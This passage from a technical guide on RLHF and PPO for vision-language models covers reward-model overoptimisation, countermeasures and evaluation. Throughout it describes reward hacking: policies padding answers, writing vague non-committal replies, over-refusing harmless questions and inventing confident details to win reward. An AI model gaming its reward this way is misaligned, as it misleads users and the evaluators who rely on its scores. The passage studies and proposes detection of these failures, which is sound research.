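In newer work, score and quality also diverge in models that take images, though with automated rewards and algorithms other than PPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the output and favoured refusals. A second also depended on keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual details. The table gives the percentage of answers that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as reward hacking.

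| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With keyword check for visual details | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

With the first reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's reward kept rising while the judged quality of its answers fell by about one point on a ten-point scale. Larger models exploited the reward less, but even at 32 billion parameters, 55% of answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. With the second reward, average quality improved at every size, but 26% of the largest model's answers got worse.

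The keyword check increased hacking at every model size because a policy can satisfy it by naming objects whether or not they are in the image. On chart questions, a vision-language judge did the checking instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual checks help only if they are reliable. This is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the policies and may miss some of the same details.

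A flaw in the reward for one skill can harm other skills. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a run with a carefully tuned checker for science and mathematics but a poor one for questions about several images. The policy learned to exploit the poor checker. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores on science-related benchmarks dropped sharply.

### What happened in LLaVA-RLHF

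The ablation in the LLaVA-RLHF paper compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter policy with and without the team's countermeasures. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general visual ability.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
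| Factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary RLHF failed to raise the MMHal-Bench score because the policy exploited the reward model by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Factual augmentation, together with extra reward terms for correctness and length, raised the score to 2.1 and recovered most of the loss on MMBench. Because the team introduced these measures at the same time, we can't tell from the table how much the facts contributed.

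The higher score on MMHal-Bench also doesn't clearly mean fewer hallucinations. The share of answers with a hallucination was 67% before reinforcement learning and 68% after it, a difference of about one answer in 96. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it rose from 55% to 57%. GPT-4 graded the answers on a scale that also rewards informative content, so the scores probably rose because the answers were more informative, not because fewer of them had hallucinations.

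The gains on LLaVA-Bench were uneven too, with the final 7-billion-parameter model improving by 14.5 points on complex reasoning questions but by only about 4 on conversation and detailed description. Complex reasoning was the only category in which longer answers earned a higher reward. Its larger gain may reflect better answers or a grader that scored longer answers higher.

### Giving the reward model facts that the policy does not see

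Factual augmentation gives the reward model a written account of the image, so that it does not depend entirely on its image vectors. It works as follows:

1. The developers choose images that people have already annotated. For photographs from COCO, a large public collection, they take the five human captions. For questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, they use the three written rationales that explain the correct answer.
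2. They place this text between the image and the question in the reward model's input, and train the model on the usual comparisons. The labels stay the same, but the model can learn to check answers against the text.
3. During PPO, the policy receives only the image and the question.
4. The reward model receives the image, the annotations, the question and the policy's answer, and returns a score.

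Suppose the captions for the motorcycle photograph describe an empty motorcycle parked by a road. The reward model can then give a lower score to answer C, the paragraph about a woman in a red helmet, even if its image vectors don't show clearly that the seat is empty. The policy doesn't get the captions, so it has to use the image to earn a higher score. The captions are needed only during training.

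The method cannot help with unannotated images unless the developers pay for new captions. It also works poorly for small details, because captions usually cover only the main contents of an image. If five captions mention a man on a street but not an umbrella, the man may or may not be holding one. A reward model that treats every unmentioned detail as false will penalise true details and encourage generic descriptions, while one that ignores omissions will fail to penalise an umbrella that the policy invented.

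Another experiment suggests the augmented reward model was still fairly weak. Sun and colleagues used it to filter out 30% to 70% of LLaVA's training data and fine-tuned a model on the rest. The LLaVA-Bench score rose by less than a point, and scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers suspect this was partly because of the reward model's limits and partly because fine-tuning did not penalize wrong answers.

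*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes PPO with a reward model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. The reference is either a known correct answer or the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. Using the fine-tuned model's answers as references makes the method usable on images without annotations, but those answers can contain hallucinations.

A few verified facts may be enough to stabilise training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a text model with rewards from an evaluator that answered questions about the model's solutions. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The problems had checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to image descriptions.

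### Correctness, completeness and length terms

Sun and colleagues added three hand-written terms to the reward model's score. On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong or irrelevant one earns 0. An unfinished answer loses 8 points. The third term depends on length:

$$\text{length term} = c \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{896}$$

Here 896 is the maximum answer length, and $c$ depends on the type of question. An answer of 224 tokens is a quarter of the maximum.

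| Question type | $c$ | Term for 224 tokens | Effect of 100 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −2.5 | −1.12 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −10 | −4.46 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.625 | +0.28 |

Another 100 tokens of description increase the total reward only if they raise the reward model's score by more than 4.46 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of almost 99% for the longer description. The length penalty therefore discourages true details as well as invented ones. In complex reasoning, by contrast, 100 tokens of harmless padding add 0.28 points to the reward. The penalty for unfinished answers limits this padding, since an answer cut off at 896 tokens would gain 2.5 points for length but lose 8 for being unfinished.

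The correctness term and the length penalty can also work against each other. If the general penalty rate applies to multiple-choice questions, a correct answer with a 224-token explanation receives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 points from these terms, while a wrong answer of 10 tokens receives −0.11. The reward model must then score the correct answer 0.39 points higher to offset the difference. Like other checks of a final answer, the correctness term does not assess the explanation.

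Correcting for length may not stop over-optimisation, because the policy can exploit something else instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but quality still declined at high divergence, perhaps more than it did without the correction.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

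As the policy changes, its answers differ more and more from those in the original comparisons. Developers can pause training, have people compare the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. If $k$ rounds of retraining divide the same total distance $d$ into equal parts, the formula from Gao and colleagues predicts an improvement in the gold score of

$$b\, d \log k$$

With the constants above and $d = 7.4$, two rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.5 to about 2.5. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add across rounds, which the paper did not test.

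*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests repeated rounds of RLHF on text models. The researchers trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but later rounds brought smaller gains.

Sun and colleagues rejected this approach as too expensive, and doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at judging images. The second objection is more serious, because another 10,000 comparisons would have cost about $3,000 at their own price, and fresh labels can expose a new exploit only if labellers notice it.

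To save labellers' time, Seed1.5-VL has the latest reward model rank the answers first. This could make the problem worse, since labellers who start from that ranking may accept the errors they are supposed to correct.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

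$$R = \mathrm{mean}(r_i) - \lambda\, \mathrm{variance}(r_i)$$

Suppose all five models give a score of 1.2 to answer A, which says that nobody is riding the motorcycle. They give answer C scores of 2.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. Both answers have a mean of 1.2, so the mean ranks them equally. C's lowest score is 0.8, and the third method with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it 0.99. Both values are below A's 1.2, so using either the lowest score or the third method ranks A first.

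The comparison works only if the models share a zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues train them with the extra loss term that pulls each pair's average score towards zero.

Coste and colleagues ran PPO on a text model, using a larger reward model to score the outputs and deliberately making a quarter of the labels wrong. The two cautious ensemble methods prevented over-optimisation with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. These experiments used synthetic preferences, and results with real human preferences are less encouraging.

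Ensembles also helped in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. In one summarisation test where the reward model picked the best of several answers, the win rate over the fine-tuned model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from different runs. But PPO still exploited flaws that all the members shared. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.

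*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training approaches the best policy for the members' average score. Independent errors cancel out in that average, but shared errors remain. Five visual reward models with the same image encoder will all miss a detail that the encoder doesn't capture, so it makes sense to use different encoders. That takes more memory than sharing one, since five separate reward models of 13 billion parameters need 130 GB for their weights alone.

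Putting several score heads on one network takes less compute than using separate reward models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads performed about as well as three separate text reward models. For images, all the heads would lack any visual detail the shared network misses, so this design does not address the main problem.

### Filtering pairs by length and stopping early

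Zang and colleagues remove training pairs in which the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one, to keep the reward model from treating length as quality. They also found that judge models inflate the scores of long answers, so dropping the filter can make the trained policy look better on benchmarks.

Filtering too much can create the opposite bias. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter answer in the other 40. Removing the 20 pairs with the largest length difference from those 60 leaves 40 of each kind. Removing 35 leaves only 25 pairs that favor the longer answer, and the reward model can learn that shorter answers are better. The filter also discards pairs in which the longer answer won because it contained more true detail. Seed1.5-VL avoids some of this loss by balancing the lengths of the answers before people compare them.

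Early stopping needs no change to the reward model. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping sooner, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. It is hard to know when to stop because the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked.

Deciding when to stop training therefore requires a measure that PPO does not optimise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested text models by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o judge the answers. With one trained verifier, the reward and GPT-4o's judgement diverged after about 450 iterations. Human judges are a safer check for image descriptions. With 200 comparisons between a checkpoint and the starting model, the win rate is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so detecting a small decline requires a larger sample. Stopping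 early keeps a better policy but leaves the reward model's flaw in place for the next run.

### Signs of each exploit and how to check for them

Growing answer length is the easiest sign of reward exploitation to log. In *RLAR* (2026), text models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers about 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards did. It is useful to track length separately for each type of question, since short factual answers and detailed descriptions can change in opposite directions. Developers can check whether the extra words help by comparing old and new answers of similar length and counting the false statements in the longer ones.

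A policy can earn reward with vague answers that sound correct but commit to nothing. During pilot runs for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, a policy learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some model-based checkers accepted it. A program that requires an exact value can catch this on questions with one known answer. The paper also recommends unit tests for the reward itself, which here would include vague answers that must score badly.

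The policy can also avoid mistakes by refusing to answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of over-cautious replies from text models after reward hacking. Measuring the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmless, answerable questions during training will show whether it is rising. A related sign is that the model more often denies that objects are present. After reinforcement learning, the smaller LLaVA-RLHF model answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions on POPE, down from 47.1%, although "yes" is correct for half of them.

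Generic descriptions contain few errors because they include few details about the particular picture. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained text models for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. For images, developers can count how many important true details each answer includes. They can also use the reward model to score the same answer with a different photograph of a similar scene. If the score hardly changes, the reward model is rewarding text that would fit almost any picture.

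Confident invented detail is the hardest exploit to spot because it reads like a good answer. In one of the LLaVA-RLHF paper's examples, a sign in an airport welcomes visitors to Houston. The fine-tuned model answered "the Houston airport". After reinforcement learning, the model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the sign showed the airport's name. The paper presents the later answer as more helpful, although, judging by the reference answer, the sign names only the city, which has two major airports.

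Checking such answers requires comparing each claim with the image, which is too slow to do for every answer. It is best to start with the answers whose scores rose most during training. Yao and colleagues found that, in several runs, answers that scored higher than the fine-tuned model's showed reward hacking more often than answers overall did. People can check every name, number, colour and object in a few dozen of these answers and in the starting model's answers to the same questions.

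## Judging the trained model

PPO trains the model to score higher on the reward model, so developers have to judge the result with measures that training did not optimise. They mostly use four kinds, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

| Evaluation | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human comparison | Which answer people prefer when they don't know which model wrote it | False details that the raters don't check |
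| Judge model on open questions | How another model, such as GPT-4o, grades or compares the answers | False details, especially in long and informative answers |
| Hallucination test | False statements about the image | True details that the model leaves out |
| Capability test | Accuracy on questions with known answers | The quality of longer answers |

LLaVA-Bench and WildVision use judge models. In LLaVA-Bench, which has around 100 questions, GPT-4 rates the model's answer alongside one written by a text-only GPT-4. The score is the first rating as a percentage of the second, so it can exceed 100.

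### What the hallucination tests count

Grading answers to POPE's yes/no questions takes no judgement, but the questions don't test what a model writes unprompted. Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers may be inconsistent with its detailed descriptions.

CHAIR does check descriptions, but only for 80 kinds of object and their synonyms. It can measure both the share of captions with at least one false mention and the share of all object mentions that are false. In answer C, the invented paragraph about the motorcycle's rider, CHAIR would count the woman as a false mention but not her red helmet or leather jacket, because neither is among the 80 objects.

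The share of captions with an error also depends heavily on length, so a model can improve its score by writing shorter captions. If each mention has a 5% chance of being false, a caption with five mentions has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 40% chance.

MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built for LLaVA-RLHF, uses open questions and covers more kinds of error. Its 96 questions span 12 topics and eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and objects missing from the image. The team chose questions that the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered with a hallucination. GPT-4 grades each answer without the image, using a list of the objects in it and a human-written answer.

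When Sun and colleagues checked the answers of two models, GPT-4's judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's 94% of the time. That is good agreement, but a 6% error rate is about six of the 96 questions, enough to hide a small difference between two models.

POPE and AMBER, which has 15,220 yes/no questions, remain in use in 2026. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) uses AMBER to test a hallucination detector, along with MHal-Detect, Gunjal and colleagues' set of marked descriptions. Several newer tests look for more specific failures:

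- *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests whether models report an essential part of an object as visible after someone has removed it from the picture.
- *ReactBench* (2026) sorts hallucinations by their cause.
- *HalluWord* (2026) tests whether models can find the hallucinated words in their own answers.
- *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which teams built systems to detect hallucinations in the output of vision-language models.

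The last two evaluate detectors, so they don't directly show whether PPO made a policy more accurate. But a good detector could be used to count the false passages in the policy's answers.

The tests themselves contain errors. POPE takes its labels from COCO's annotations, and *RePOPE* (2025) found enough mistakes in them to change how models rank. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that sometimes answers after a single look at the image. Under POPE's labels, 234 of those answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's, 137 of the 234 were correct, 41 dropped out because the question was ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. For strong models, a difference of a point or two on the original POPE may therefore reflect label errors.

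*Measuring the Measurers* (2024) checks whether hallucination tests give consistent results when researchers repeat them or use an equivalent version, and whether they measure what they should. It finds both kinds of problem in existing tests.

### LLaVA-RLHF against its starting model

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other models. The improvement over the fine-tuned models that PPO started from was only 16% at 7 billion parameters and 4% at 13 billion.

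| Measure | 7B, fine-tuned | 7B, after RLHF | 13B, fine-tuned | 13B, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 67% | 68% | 55% | 57% |
| POPE F1 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 60.1 |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The original LLaVA scored 1.11 on MMHal-Bench and hallucinated in 84% of its answers. Fine-tuning on better data raised the score to 2.43 and lowered the hallucination rate to 55%. Someone comparing only LLaVA and LLaVA-RLHF would have attributed these gains to PPO.

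The MMHal-Bench score could rise without a fall in hallucinations because the scale also rewards informativeness. An answer with no hallucination gets 3 to 6 points and one with a hallucination gets 0 to 2, depending on how informative it is, so a detailed false answer scores two points more than an uninformative false one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the scale can also favour short or evasive answers, since an answer that makes no definite claim contains no hallucination.

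With 96 questions, the change in the hallucination rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The results are compatible with a modest fall or a modest rise. The hallucination rate also treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with five. If the trained model made more claims per answer, its error rate per claim could have fallen even if the hallucination rate stayed the same, but the paper does not report errors per claim.

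POPE gives a more detailed picture than its F1 score suggests. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. Since half the correct answers are "yes", we can work out both kinds of error from the published accuracy and the share of "yes" answers:

| POPE, average of its three parts | 7B, fine-tuned | 7B, after RLHF | 13B, fine-tuned | 13B, after RLHF |
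|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Absent objects that the model says are present | 14% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Present objects that the model says are absent | 20% | 25% | 24% | 27% |

After RLHF, both models reported fewer absent objects, which reduces one kind of hallucination, but they missed more real ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models seem to have become more inclined to answer "no" rather than better at recognising objects.

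Sun and colleagues also had three people compare the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. At 7 billion parameters, they preferred the RLHF model's answer 35 times and the fine-tuned model's 20 times, with 41 ties. At 13 billion, the result was 49 to 11, with 36 ties.

Excluding ties, the RLHF model won 64% of the comparisons at the smaller size, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 75%. At the larger size it won 82%, with an interval of about 70% to 89%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.022 for the smaller model, apparently from a one-sided test. An exact two-sided test gives about 0.06, so the evidence that people preferred the RLHF model at the smaller size is weaker than the paper suggests, though the evidence at the larger size is strong.

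Each set of votes adds up to 96, the number of questions in MMHal-Bench, so the raters probably compared answers to those questions. If so, they preferred the larger RLHF model on questions designed to provoke hallucinations, even though GPT-4 found hallucinations in slightly more of its answers. The paper presents the study as evidence of helpfulness and reports no separate vote on accuracy.

Together, these results support the claim that RLHF made the answers more helpful, especially for the larger model, but they do not show that it made hallucinations less common overall.

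The motorcycle example shows how a preference can hide this difference. The RLHF model's answer includes a long hedge about the rider's gender but omits the fact that nobody is riding.

A rater could reasonably prefer this answer to the fine-tuned model's claim that the rider is a man, because this answer avoids a false claim about gender. GPT-4 might also pass it, because the grading instructions allow uncertainty and encourage detailed analysis. But the answer still assumes there is a rider. Asking directly whether a person is on the motorcycle would show whether the model had recognised that the seat was empty.

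The MMBench results do not show whether RLHF harms other abilities. The paper lists 1,031 questions for this test, so each score is uncertain by about three points. The smaller model's fall of 0.7 points and much of the larger model's rise of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. Results from two model sizes are also little evidence for Sun and colleagues' expectation that larger models avoid such losses.

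### IXC-2.5-Chat and the effect of length

Zang and colleagues report much larger gains on open questions for IXC-2.5-Chat, which they trained with PPO from their fine-tuned model, IXC-2.5.

| Test | What it covers | Fine-tuned | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision | Users' questions, with a judge model | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| MIA-Bench | Following instructions, with a judge model | 80.4 | 84.0 |
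| MM-MT | Following instructions, with a judge model | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| MM-Vet v2 | Mixed visual skills, with a judge model | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| MMBench | General knowledge | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| MMMU | University-level knowledge | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 69.0 | 70.0 |

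Scores on the knowledge and document tests stayed roughly level, which suggests that PPO did little harm to these abilities. TextVQA rose by 3.1 points, but ChartQA fell by 1.7, even though some of the PPO questions were about documents. An average over the three reading tests would hide the loss on charts.

All the large gains are on tests where a judge model compares or grades open answers. Zang and colleagues also trained a version without the length filter on the reward model's comparisons.

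| Reward data | Average tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With length filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Without length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

Without the filter, answers grew by 32% and all four scores rose. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the judge models' preference for long answers, which the judging instructions do not penalise. They kept the filter because they valued the user's experience more than the scores.

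The paper's explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The unfiltered reward model also trained on more pairs, which may have made it better, and some of the extra text may have been useful. People would have to compare the two versions to find out. The experiment does show that a change that lengthens answers can raise every judged score, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of a better model.

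Length probably doesn't explain most of the 37-point gain on WildVision, since 87 extra tokens added only 1.6 points. But the paper doesn't report the average length of the fine-tuned model's answers, so we can't estimate how much of the gain came from length. In another test, IXC-2.5-Chat wrote four answers to each question and the reward model picked one. The WildVision score rose to 77.7 while the average length grew by only nine tokens, so a reward model can raise the judge's scores without making answers much longer.

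### Why judge models favour informative answers

A judge model may prefer an answer because it is more detailed, even when both answers are the same length. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested judge models on pairs of answers that people had already compared. They had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image.

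GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. Restricting the test to answers of similar length reduced this gap from 59 points to 45, so length explained only part of it.

The judges also made little use of the images. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.5%, and no judge in this comparison lost more than about four points. Yet the same models often answered the question correctly when asked directly. One example was a question about the name of a park, which the photograph doesn't reveal. The model recognised this when answering the question itself, but when judging, it chose an answer with an invented name.

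If the judge has the same bias as the reward model, it will score the policy's added details as an improvement. The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. Zou and colleagues assume that people who chose the less informative answer did so because it was more accurate, but some may have preferred a shorter or clearer reply.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also tests judges on text questions paired with an unnecessary or blank image.

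Judges differ in how answer length affects their preferences, so developers need to test the one they plan to use. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of text models, two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured answers with added filler, Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a useful test that pairs a short correct answer with a long incorrect one containing detailed reasoning.

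Zou and colleagues reduce the bias by having the judge correct both answers against the image and combine the corrections into one reference answer. The judge then compares the original answers with this reference. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, agreement rose from 26% to 45%, so the judge still got most of these wrong. In a timing test with a smaller model, the method took about twice as long.

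Human raters have a length bias too. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates speech models, people favoured longer responses by 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for judge models. Blind human comparisons therefore still need to control for length.

### Other results from PPO

Few later studies test PPO with human preferences as thoroughly as these two. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) lists five examples of reinforcement learning on vision-language models, of which only LLaVA-RLHF has a reward model trained on human preferences. The clearest fall in hallucinations comes from Jing and Du's segment-level rewards, which relied on AI-generated labels instead of human feedback.

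Results for video are even scarcer. Zang and colleagues included questions about videos in PPO training, but they reported results for the trained policy only on images.

To improve safety, *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one reward model for helpfulness and a second model that scores harm. PPO then maximised the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score below a limit, with a KL penalty on each token. GPT-4o compared the trained models with their starting models, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table shows the results on the team's own test set.

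| Starting model | Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-RLHF | 43.5% | 73.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Safe RLHF-V | 57.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Safe RLHF-V | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Safe RLHF-V | 58.0% | 63.0% |

The two methods look similar on helpfulness for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but one made the answers less safe and the other made them safer, which supports measuring safety separately. The results are weaker evidence of how people would rate the models, because GPT-4o made all the comparisons and may have favoured the more informative answers. The win rates also don't measure hallucination, so an answer judged safe and helpful could still describe the image wrongly.

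### A minimum evaluation

An evaluation that could tell a more accurate model from a more talkative one needs at least five parts.

1. **Compare with the fine-tuned model.** Use the exact model that PPO started from, with the same questions, image resolution and sampling settings. Comparisons with older models mix the effect of PPO with that of better fine-tuning data.

2. **Control for length.** Report the average length of both models' answers, and repeat the comparison on pairs whose lengths differ by less than about 10%. Such pairs may be unusual, so it also helps to ask both models for answers of a fixed length, such as 50 words. If a judge model does the comparing, first test it on short correct answers against long incorrect ones.

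3. **Count false claims.** Split each answer into separate claims and have people check them against the image. Suppose the fine-tuned model makes 8 claims per answer, 2 of them false, and the trained model makes 16, 3 of them false. The error rate falls from 25% to 19%, but each answer now contains more false statements. Developers should report both numbers, along with how many important true details the answers include, so that a model can't win by saying almost nothing.

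4. **Test for lost abilities.** Check charts, documents, counting, mathematics and safety separately, because an average can hide a loss. For each test, count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. This shows small changes more clearly than comparing two overall scores.

5. **Have people compare a blind sample.** Ask which answer has fewer false statements and, as a separate question, which is more helpful. Show the answers in random order, allow ties and report a confidence interval. With 400 comparisons that are not ties, the win rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Reliably telling a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 800. If two-fifths of the comparisons are ties, as in Sun and colleagues' study, that means collecting more than 1,300.

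## Choosing between PPO and other training methods

A team with a fine-tuned vision-language model and a set of human comparisons can use methods other than PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. GRPO still uses reinforcement learning, but without a value model. The table shows what each method needs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the sizes used in the smaller LLaVA-RLHF.

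| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | A reward model, or a program that checks answers | The same | Pairs of answers with a preference label |
| Networks | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Policy, reference and reward models | Policy and reference model |
| Memory for weights | 80 GB | 54 GB | 28 GB |
| New answers during training | One or more per question | Several per question | None |

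### How DPO removes the reward model

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total $Z$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this equation backwards. Given the best policy, we can work out the reward that it maximises. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

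Nobody can calculate $Z$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same image and question. The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)$$

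This is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of each score. In the motorcycle example, the reference model gives answer A (nobody is riding) a probability of 0.2 and answer B (a man is riding) a probability of 0.799. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training moves the probabilities to 0.4 for A and 0.55 for B, the difference inside $\sigma$ is 0.107 and the loss falls to 0.641.

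Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO runs much like supervised fine-tuning, on a fixed dataset. It doesn't require training a reward model, keeping a value model accurate, or generating answers between updates, which is slow.

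### What DPO gives up

The policy gets no feedback on the answers it currently generates. Suppose training changes the probability of A to 0.1, B to 0.01 and C, the false paragraph about a woman in a red helmet, to 0.89. The loss on the pair falls to 0.526, even though the correct answer is half as likely as before and the policy now usually gives C. The pair contains only A and B, so the loss does not depend on where the rest of the probability went. PPO would soon sample C, and a good reward model would give it a low score.

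The example is extreme, but a milder form is common. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, observed that the preferred answer often becomes less likely during DPO, because the loss rewards only the gap between the two answers. They add an anchor, a second loss that pushes the preferred answer's probability above its level in the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)}\right)$$

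Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, found that removing such an anchor from their method lowered the average over five benchmarks from 63.4 to 61.2, a bigger drop than removing any other part caused.

### How DPO can ignore the image

DPO can learn the same text-only shortcut as reward models. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run with every image removed. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench. If the preferred answers share a style, the policy can lower its loss by using that style regardless of the image.

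*VaPR* attributes the weaker results of DPO on POVID partly to larger differences in wording between the paired answers, which the training treats as if they were informative. Matching the two answers in style and length makes this less likely.

Another remedy is to compare images as well as answers. mDPO adds a loss that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. It trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher probability with the original photograph than with a random crop of less than 20% of it. The table compares this method, including the anchor, with plain DPO on the same pairs. The table's AMBER results come from image descriptions, not from the benchmark's yes/no questions.

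| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
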